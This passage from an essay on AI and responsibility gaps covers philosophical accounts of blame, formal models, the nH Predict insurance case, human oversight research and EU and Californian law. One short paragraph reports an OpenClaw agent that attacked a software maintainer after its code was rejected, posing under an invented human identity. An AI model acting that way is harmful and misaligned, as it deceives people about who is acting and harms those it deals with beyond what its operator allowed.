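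Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this remainder and argue that it is nothing to worry about. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of their view, society must reduce a technology's total risk and minimise the risk to each person. If it has done both, and the technology fails as rarely as engineers can manage, some accidents will have no culprit. People already accept this when a well-built bridge collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison nearly assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it would mean for AI. This reply is fair for now, though it doesn't show that nobody could write such standards. Until somebody does, a company can call almost any failure unforeseeable, and it will be hard to prove otherwise.

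### Gaps without machines

Large organisations caused harms with no clear culprit long before they used AI. On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual whose fault seemed serious enough for a fitting penalty. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses this as an example of a responsibility gap. Political theorists use the term *problem of many hands* for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible.

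A gap doesn't need many people, however. Da Silva repeats another of Pettit's cases, about a firm that its employees own. A committee of three must decide whether to cut everyone's pay in order to fund a safety measure, and the rules tell it to do so only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. The members might vote like this:

| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can people bear the pay cut? | Does the member favour the cut? |
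|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee imposes the cut because each question gets two votes out of three, although every member thinks the cut is a mistake and could honestly say so to an angry employee. Like SmartCredit at the bank, the voting rule takes in human judgments and produces a decision that none of the humans made. The members may still be responsible for using the rule, just as a bank may be responsible for using its software. But if they had good reason to adopt it and no reason to expect this result, they have the same excuse as the careful hospital.

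Some people dismiss the worry about AI because of these cases, since society has lived with companies and committees for centuries. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that gaps in culpability are not new but think that AI creates new versions of them. The ferry inquiry could question the crew and managers about their thinking, but nobody can usefully question SmartCredit. Nor does it help Lucie that companies were already hard to blame. The old cases are a stronger objection to the choice that Matthias offered, because if committees and shipping companies leave gaps too, society could give up learning machines and still not get full responsibility back.

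### Could the AI system be responsible?

If no member of the committee is responsible for the pay cut, perhaps the committee itself is. The philosopher Christian List extended this idea to AI in 2021. A company can pursue goals and make judgments that don't match those of any one member, and people hold it responsible in its own right. Companies are presumably not conscious, so consciousness cannot be a requirement for responsibility. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could be responsible on the same grounds if it could recognise moral considerations and act on them. Until AI systems can do this, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if someone else had agreed to take on the liability.

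SmartCredit fails List's test because it cannot take moral considerations into account. An agent built on a language model is a harder case, since it can discuss reasons and change its plans, but it is unclear whether it means anything by its words. Even such an agent is not fully comparable to a company, because a company acts through people. A fine or a scandal can change how its directors behave, since they have money and reputations to lose.

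Others want to avoid asking what an AI system really is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies give out to solve practical problems. Societies can split the bundle, so an AI system might be open to sanctions without having the right to vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Maritime law offers a closer model. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so the law lets people sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay them.

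Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A court could take the agent's money or "arrest" its software, provided the law had given the agent a fixed identity, for example by requiring registration.

*No One to Blame* (2026), by Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, makes the case against, arguing that an AI system cannot go to prison, feel remorse or be a defendant in court, and that neither engineering nor regulation can change this. Leibo and colleagues can answer the objection about being a defendant, because legislatures decide what people can sue, as ships and companies show. But they have no answer to the objection about remorse, since a victim of the ownerless agent might get compensation from its account but nobody would be sorry.

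Money may be all that the victim needs, and the proposal is sensible for an agent that truly has no owner. It would help Lucie much less. Suing a ship works well because the owner will pay to get it back. SmartCredit has no money of its own, so any fine would fall on the bank, which she could have pursued anyway. Making SmartCredit a legal person would mainly give the bank something else to blame. Nguyen and colleagues borrow the term *accountability sink* for a system that absorbs blame in this way, and they note that some organisations benefit from such arrangements and deliberately maintain them.

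They also compiled a checklist of 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a maintainer of an open-source software project after the project rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so people could name only the agent.

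This case is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because somebody started the agent and may have been fully culpable. The problem here is identifying that person, and registration might solve it. Nguyen and colleagues say that no amount of effort can achieve accountability while such an arrangement lasts, but they accept that people can sometimes change the arrangement.

### Too many people to blame

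Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), takes the opposite view, that AI leaves more people responsible than we can deal with. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, not blameworthiness. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if she is not at fault.

Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened and some assurance that he had been careful. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I promise to take my children to the beach and then cannot, my reason for going still gives me a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. In the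 same way, the driver's duty to avoid accidents continues after the accident as a duty to answer for it.

Kiener then describes a crash with two causes. Carol designed a self-driving car's software to speed up whenever the road is clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The testers, the regulators and the people who designed the dashboard must answer for it too, and no one is less responsible because the others are also responsible.

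Nobody can call hundreds of people to account, but picking out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that some of them could step forward and take responsibility, which would make it fair to hold them to it. In Lucie's case, the choice seems less arbitrary than he fears, because the bank has the records and the money and can reverse the refusal. That gives her good reason to start there. Kiener accepts that it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first.

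If he is right, premise 1 is false for answerability, because the lorry driver must answer for something he could neither foresee nor control. But the premise may still be true for blame. Kiener accepts that there may be nobody to blame, and asks what purpose blame would serve if people already answered for the harm they had caused. That depends on why people should have to answer for decisions.

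Kiener's answer to the gap is also weaker than it looks. The lorry driver can fulfil his duty by saying that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. If 30 people from the bank and its suppliers each wrote Lucie a letter saying much the same, they would all have answered in Kiener's sense, but she still would not know why her score was 550. She would also have to show that she had suffered a harm they ought to have prevented. A refusal based on a false score might count, but it is less clear that a refusal based on an accurate score would.

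### Changing what responsibility means

Kiener thinks strict answerability has always been part of morality. Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler argued in 2022 that the dispute is partly about which concept of responsibility people ought to use. They propose treating this as a design problem, by asking what people need the concept for and choosing the version that best serves that purpose. Someone who thought its main purpose was to make powerful organisations careful might close the gap by revising premise 1, so that a bank was responsible for whatever its software did, foreseeable or not.

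Changing the definition of responsibility can look like cheating, because it cannot settle what Lucie wants to know, which is whether anyone wronged her. But people have stretched the concept before, when they began to hold companies responsible as well as the individuals in them, and few would now go back. The change works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. A community can decide who has to explain a harm or pay for it, because someone has to do those tasks, but it cannot make a manager blameworthy in the same way. If she could not have known about the error, condemning her for it would be unfair, however the community defined responsibility.

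### Divided power: a worked example

Some researchers have replaced intuitions about responsibility with definitions that are precise enough for proofs. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study decisions in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier agents did. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if it happened and the agent had some action that would have guaranteed its prevention, whatever the other agents did. In symbols, if vᵢ is the action of agent i and γ means that the outcome is acceptable, agent i is responsible when

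¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

The first part means that the outcome was unacceptable. The rest means that, given what the earlier agents had done, agent i could have made a choice that guaranteed an acceptable outcome, whatever choices came later.

Their example has two agents and no AI. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board supports his petition and the governor then grants it. Suppose that he is innocent. The decision tree branches once for the board and once for the governor, which gives four paths:

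| Board | Governor | Outcome | Who is counterfactually responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Execution | No one |
| Refuses | Grants | Execution | No one |
| Supports | Refuses | Execution | The governor |
| Supports | Grants | Prisoner lives | There is no harm to answer for |

On the third path the governor is responsible, because he could have saved the prisoner by granting clemency. On the first path he is not responsible, because nothing he does can help once the board has refused, and in practice the case would not even reach him. The board is not responsible either. Supporting the petition would not have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the governor might then have refused clemency. An innocent man dies and, under the definition, no one is responsible.

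Matthias's gap comes from ignorance, but here everyone knows exactly what each combination of choices will do. This gap comes from how the rules divide power, so better information would not close it. A bank could build the same structure by requiring both a passing SmartCredit score and a loan officer's approval.

Jiang and Naumov acknowledge a rival definition on which an agent is responsible for what its action guaranteed. On that definition the board is responsible, since its refusal made the execution certain. Their own definition, counterfactual responsibility, is based on the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. They take the principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to attack it. He imagined a neuroscientist who is ready to force a man to do something if the man hesitates. The man does it without hesitating, so he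 is responsible, although he could not have done otherwise. Counterfactual responsibility is therefore best treated as a measure of who could have prevented a harm, which is only part of what makes people responsible.

In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov ask who is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. In the clemency case it is the board, because by supporting the petition it could have ensured that either the prisoner lived or the governor was responsible for his death. They call this second-order responsibility and give a more everyday example. If a reviewer neglects a conference paper, the reviewer is responsible, but if nobody assigned a reviewer, the committee chair is. They prove that when n agents each act once in a fixed sequence, someone is always responsible at some order no higher than n.

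This is encouraging for anyone who designs institutions, because some agent is always responsible in a process of this kind. But that agent could be a piece of software. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now, which is a moral judgment and not part of the proof. It can also be hard to check that a process leaves no gaps in responsibility. One has to show that for every combination of actions with a bad outcome, some agent had a choice that would have prevented that outcome whatever choices came later. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π₃-complete, and computer scientists know no efficient general method for solving such problems.

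### The impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a bolder claim. They say they have proved that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can be legitimate. They require four things of a legitimate assignment:

- An agent gets a share of the responsibility only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
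- An agent's share cannot be larger than the probability with which it could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one agent gets a share that is more than trivial.
- All the shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns groups in which humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop, as when a trader reacts to a program that is reacting to the trader. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, found by multiplying a measure of how often it acts outside what a human would approve by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no human or AI agent in the loop can foresee its results with a probability above 1 − Λ. The second requirement then limits each share to 1 − Λ, so in a loop of k agents the shares add up to at most k(1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/k, this total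 is less than one and the last requirement fails.

In the trading system example, the smallest loop has three agents, so the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each agent can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility and all three together at most 0.9, which leaves 0.1 that nobody can bear.

The proof also assumes that each AI agent acts as if it mixed a policy that humans approve with one of its own. It assumes that an agent can foresee an outcome, at least a little, if and only if the agent has some effect on it. Finally, it assumes that the loop settles into a single stable result.

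Few of the institutions in the earlier sections come close to meeting these conditions. Robodebt had no autonomy and no loop. SmartCredit produces a score and the bank acts on it, so there is no loop unless the bank uses its own refusals to train the next version. Tibebu and Shemtaga's three main examples also fall outside the theorem. Their hospital scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667, their trading firm scores 0.621, and their government office has no loops. The figure of 0.7 is for a hypothetical, more autonomous version of the trading firm. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this only checks that the mathematics is consistent. The theorem also requires a stable result, which excludes some worrying cases, such as trading programs that drive one another into a crash.

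Even where the conditions hold, the theorem depends on four requirements, and the second is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so his share of the responsibility could not exceed a sixth. Nobody else did anything, so five sixths would be left over. The requirements therefore produce a responsibility gap even when one person acts alone and no computer is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that legitimate assignments always exist below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least one, and here the total is only one sixth.

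The requirement that the shares add up to one is also doubtful, because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided. If Carol and Dan are each fully responsible for the crash, as Kiener's view allows, their shares add up to two. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the requirement by pointing out that courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, but this supports Kiener's view better than theirs. They concede that the impossibility disappears if a group can bear responsibility as a group.

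The theorem does not account for the bank, because it concerns outcomes that, by definition, only the agents inside the loop can affect. A bank that built the loop and could switch it off also affects what the loop produces. But the model takes the loop as given, so it leaves out the decision to build it, which is largely what Lucie is complaining about.

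## Does a human reviewer keep an AI decision accountable?

Organisations that use AI to make decisions often promise that a person will check them. Suppose a loan officer at Lucie's bank reviewed every SmartCredit refusal before it went out and could overturn any she thought wrong. SmartCredit would then only be advising the officer. The officer would make the decision, and Lucie could hold her responsible for it. This would require no new theory of responsibility, because a person who follows bad advice when she could have rejected it is responsible for following it.

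The weak point is "could have rejected it". A button marked "override" is not enough.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine each decision. An officer who has to clear 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites a ProPublica review that found doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months. A lawsuit alleges that they rejected claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors signed the rejections without reviewing them.

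She also needs the competence to judge an application without the software, and enough information to disagree with it. The number 550 alone gives her no basis for disagreeing, but Lucie's file and a letter explaining the late card payments may give her information that SmartCredit lacks. She must have the authority to change the outcome herself, not just to pass a note to somebody who can. And the bank must not penalize her for using that authority, even slightly. If she has to fill in a form whenever she overrides the score but never when she agrees with it, she will learn to agree.

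These conditions can be partly met, and the officer is then partly responsible. An officer with two minutes per file is still responsible for missing an obvious mistake. Lucie should hold whoever decided that two minutes were enough responsible for the less obvious ones.

### nH Predict

The best-documented test of these conditions comes from American health insurance. Americans over 65 can get Medicare, their public insurance, through a private insurer under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. If a patient leaves hospital too weak to go home, the insurer may have to pay for a stay in a nursing home with daily nursing or therapy. UnitedHealth is the largest of these insurers. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages such stays and uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long they will last.

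Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the program for the health news site STAT in 2023, in four articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar patients among six million earlier ones and predicts the length of stay and a discharge date. For one patient, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, it predicted 16.6 days. Her insurer, a client of naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help.

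UnitedHealth Group's lawyers describe the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Coordinators may approve further days but not refuse them. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, they pass the case to a medical director, a licensed physician with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. By the lawyers' account, nH Predict only helps people plan, and a physician makes every denial.

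That design is better than many, because the software cannot end anyone's care and a junior employee can extend it. But internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that the company told coordinators to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the program predicted in 2022, and within less than 1 per cent in 2023. The company measured this across a group of patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for a total of 101.

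A 1 per cent target is far too tight for a single caseload, even when it applies to the total, so that patients who recover early offset those who recover late. Suppose a coordinator has 30 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. The predictions are right on average, but individual stays typically differ from them by eight days in either direction. The average stay for the group will typically be off by about a day and a half (8 ÷ √30), or nearly 9 per cent, through chance alone. The coordinator would miss the target almost half the time however well she worked. She cannot make anyone heal faster, so her main way to improve her figure is to recommend denials sooner.

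naviHealth replied that it based the target on company-wide data, used it as one measure among several, and did not judge anyone on it in isolation. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom the company fired in 2023, said that supervisors held her to it personally. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, so her dismissal doesn't prove that the target could cost someone a job. Even on the company's version, though, a coordinator's one power was to approve more days, and the target counted against her when she used it.

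The doubt about the medical directors is whether they had enough time and information. In 2021 coordinators complained that a physician kept overruling their recommendations to extend care, and a supervisor told them the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Some of the patients still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. The company said it trains its physicians to read everything and had not heard of the complaint. One remark about one physician doesn't show how the others worked, but a physician who skipped the notes would have had little to go on besides a summary and a predicted date.

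Coordinators were short of time too. One had 27 patients when a reporter visited, down from a recent 40, and said it was impossible to deal with all of them properly. Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what a patient would need, but they objected to managers turning its estimate into a deadline.

Further review did not reliably correct mistakes. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealth stopped paying a couple of days after that. She appealed to the insurer and then to an outside body, and lost both times. In November a judge ordered the insurer to pay for the whole stay, which had cost almost $40,000. The outside body had no obvious reason to favour UnitedHealth, so either the case was closer than it looks or its reviewers were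 also not very thorough. Patients who won an appeal sometimes got a new denial within days. One former case manager said her supervisor had told her to request new records right after a patient won so that the review could start again.

### What the overturned denials can show

The 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict is an allegation from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that it refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The same lawsuit puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2 per cent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how often denials were wrong for the other 99.8 per cent.

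In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published newer figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. According to a summary by the American Hospital Association, naviHealth refused 14 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing home, while insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11 per cent. The insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients or their doctors appealed.

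These refusals kept people out of nursing homes rather than cutting their stays short, so they are not evidence that nH Predict's dates were wrong, but they are better evidence about the human reviewers. UnitedHealth maintains that only physicians refuse care. If so, physicians made decisions that the insurers reversed almost every time someone appealed. The appealed refusals are not a random sample, and new documents may have settled some of the appeals. Even so, a reviewer who had read the file and understood the rules should have been able to defend more than 3 per cent of the appealed refusals.

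In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealth about these findings. They recalled the subcommittee's earlier conclusion that insurers' employees may have been under pressure to follow the machine's recommendations, and asked what the company had done since October 2025 to stop predictions from unduly influencing its clinicians.

### The lawsuit

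In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' other legal claims but let them argue that the company had broken this promise. So the court may have to determine who makes a decision when software proposes it and a physician signs it.

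In March, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgment. The company also had to disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators, and who sat on its internal AI Review Board. It did not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. That limit makes sense in a dispute about human review. The code might show how the program arrived at 17 days, but staff targets are a better guide to whether anyone felt free to disagree. Elkins left the question of whether nH Predict had made coverage decisions for later in the case.

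The families also argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that customers paid for insurance with a promised review process and got software instead, so the policies were worth less than they cost. On this argument, human review is part of the product. If the argument succeeds, a customer could be owed money even if the program's prediction about her was right. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence against this claim, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

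The court has not yet certified a class, which would let the families sue on behalf of other customers. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a target of about December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September, Elkins moved one deadline and told the two sides to propose new dates for others, so the trial may slip. At the earliest, it would begin more than five years after the insurer stopped paying for Lokken.

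### How people use algorithmic advice

naviHealth's staff had targets to meet and large caseloads. Researchers have also tested reviewers who had neither, and many of them still followed bad advice.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians trained in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent on average, and the group with sound advice scored about 85 per cent.

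Experience gives human reviewers some protection against an AI system's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 per cent of the answers right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 45 per cent, so even the experts failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

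Using AI may also erode a reviewer's skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, before and after their clinics introduced software that points out growths. In examinations without the software, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and about 22 per cent after. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so some other change may explain the drop. If the software was the cause, a reviewer who starts out competent can lose the skill that qualified her for the job.

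Review can also go well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, whose results Veronica Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, software scored each mammogram for risk. Radiologists then read it once or twice, depending on the score, and decided whom to call back. They found 29 per cent more cancers than radiologists using the standard method, in which two people read every image, and they did 44 per cent less reading without raising significantly more false alarms. The trial showed that people and software together can do better than people working in the usual way, but it had no group in which software decided alone, so we cannot tell how much the radiologists added.

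The evidence on judges is mixed. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1,900 Wisconsin cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that about nine in ten judges elsewhere in the United States did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. Giving every reviewer the same freedom to override may therefore improve decisions in some courtrooms and worsen them in others.

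A special awe of machines does not explain all of this. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed both kinds of advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. This pattern did not appear in the third, which tested civil servants soon after the childcare benefits affair. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful, which is plausible but hard to test.

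One common remedy is to give reviewers an explanation of each output. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of earlier research, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that detailed explanations can overload busy people and make them more likely to accept the system's advice. They also describe the opposite problem, in which people reject a system's good advice after seeing it make one mistake.

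Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion in 2022, after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Lucie's bank could test its own oversight without much difficulty by slipping some files with deliberately wrong scores into the loan officer's pile each month and counting how many the officer caught. If she caught one in five, the bank could no longer claim that her review made its refusals safe.

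### When the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot catch errors may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame for them. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

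One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled a plane they might have kept in the air. The pilots made errors, and public accounts concentrated on those. But automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and this crew had to take over when the speed readings had just failed.

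Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes of cars whose control a human and a machine shared. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. A reviewer who approves a wrong output has also made a mistake by failing to catch it, so she is nearly always in the situation where participants blamed the machine less. But they were judging drivers, and might be more lenient toward a loan officer who had two minutes per file.

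The nH Predict case fits Elish's idea only in part. Coordinators faced the anger in person, and Lynch said that family members screamed at her and that she told them she was just a messenger. But the families are suing the companies that set the targets and have not named a coordinator or a medical director as a defendant. UnitedHealth's defence, however, would shift the blame to individual physicians. If they made every denial, the wrong ones were their mistakes and had little to do with the program or the people who chose it. The defence may be correct, but it would be more convincing if the company could show how often its medical directors disagreed with the predicted date.

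### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners adopted the phrase *meaningful human control* in the debate over autonomous weapons because they wanted to require more than a soldier pressing a button. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a patient still needs daily nursing, that is a reason to keep paying for it, and the decision should change if the patient no longer needs it. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

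Neither condition requires a human reviewer. A well-designed system could meet both without anyone checking individual cases, while a process with a human at every step could still fail both. This is an advantage of the account, but the account doesn't specify whose reasons the system has to track. Ross and Herman's evidence suggests that naviHealth's process responded rather well to an insurer's reasons for wanting short stays and badly to patients' reasons for needing long ones. Medicare's coverage rules determine which reasons should have counted, so the process failed the tracking condition if it cut off coverage for people who met those rules.

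Tracing is harder to assess. The coordinators knew what the target did to patients but had no power over it. The executives had that power, and the documents in the lawsuit may reveal how much they knew. If one person understood the effects and another could change them, neither was in control.

The Swedish screening process has a better claim to accountability. The radiologists decided whom to call back on medical grounds, and the researchers measured how many cancers the process found and how many false alarms it raised. Somebody could therefore say what the system did and answer for using it. But this was a closely watched trial, and it did not set out to test either condition. A busy clinic using the same software might not give its radiologists as much time, or count their mistakes. No organization seems to have published enough evidence to show that a deployed process meets both conditions.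 That evidence would include how often reviewers overrule the software, what happens to them when they do, and how often they are right.

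## Whom does the law hold to account?

The families suing UnitedHealth are relying on a promise in the company's own insurance documents. Most people who lose a loan or a job because of a machine's decision have no such promise, so legislators in Europe and the United States have created duties that don't depend on one. Some laws limit the decisions a machine may make alone, which could get Lucie a human hearing. Others give her a right to an explanation, and still others make a company pay for harm regardless of what its system did.

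### Decisions made by machine alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is almost exactly Lucie's case.

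The right has exceptions. A company may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Lucie's bank would probably rely on the contract or on a consent box she ticked. It would still have to let her bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the refusal. In practice, Article 22 often allows the machine to decide and gives the person a way to object afterwards.

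The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a bank could have a loan officer glance at each refusal before sending it and then claim that no machine had decided alone. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan.

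The court was worried that if the lender alone counted as having made a decision, it would owe the applicant information it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had the information, would owe nothing. The court's ruling put the duty to inform the applicant on SCHUFA.

The ruling also made the influence of the score matter more than the presence of a human. If Lucie's bank bought its scores from an agency and its officers followed them 99 times in 100, Article 22 would probably still cover the scores, even though the officers signed the decisions. But the court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply. It might not apply where staff overrule one score in five, and if a lender keeps no count of overrides, it is hard for anyone to prove that it does.

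The EU's AI Act requires that humans be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Under Article 14, the maker of such a system must design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against trusting it too much, and disregard or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These rules cover much of what a loan officer would need, but they set no minimum time per file and do not forbid a bank to penalise her for disagreeing with the system. Article 14 also does not give Lucie a right to have anyone look at her case.

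These duties do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in a separate bill to reword Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Britain has already rewritten its own version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more decisions by machine alone, with safeguards. The Act treats a decision as automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, which is a better test than whether a human was present.

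California chose a narrower target with Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one *primarily*, a human must corroborate the result, using either the data the system used or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

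The worker must also get a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and naming a contact. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) compares the law with a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Under the law he signed, an employer may still let software alone reject a job applicant.

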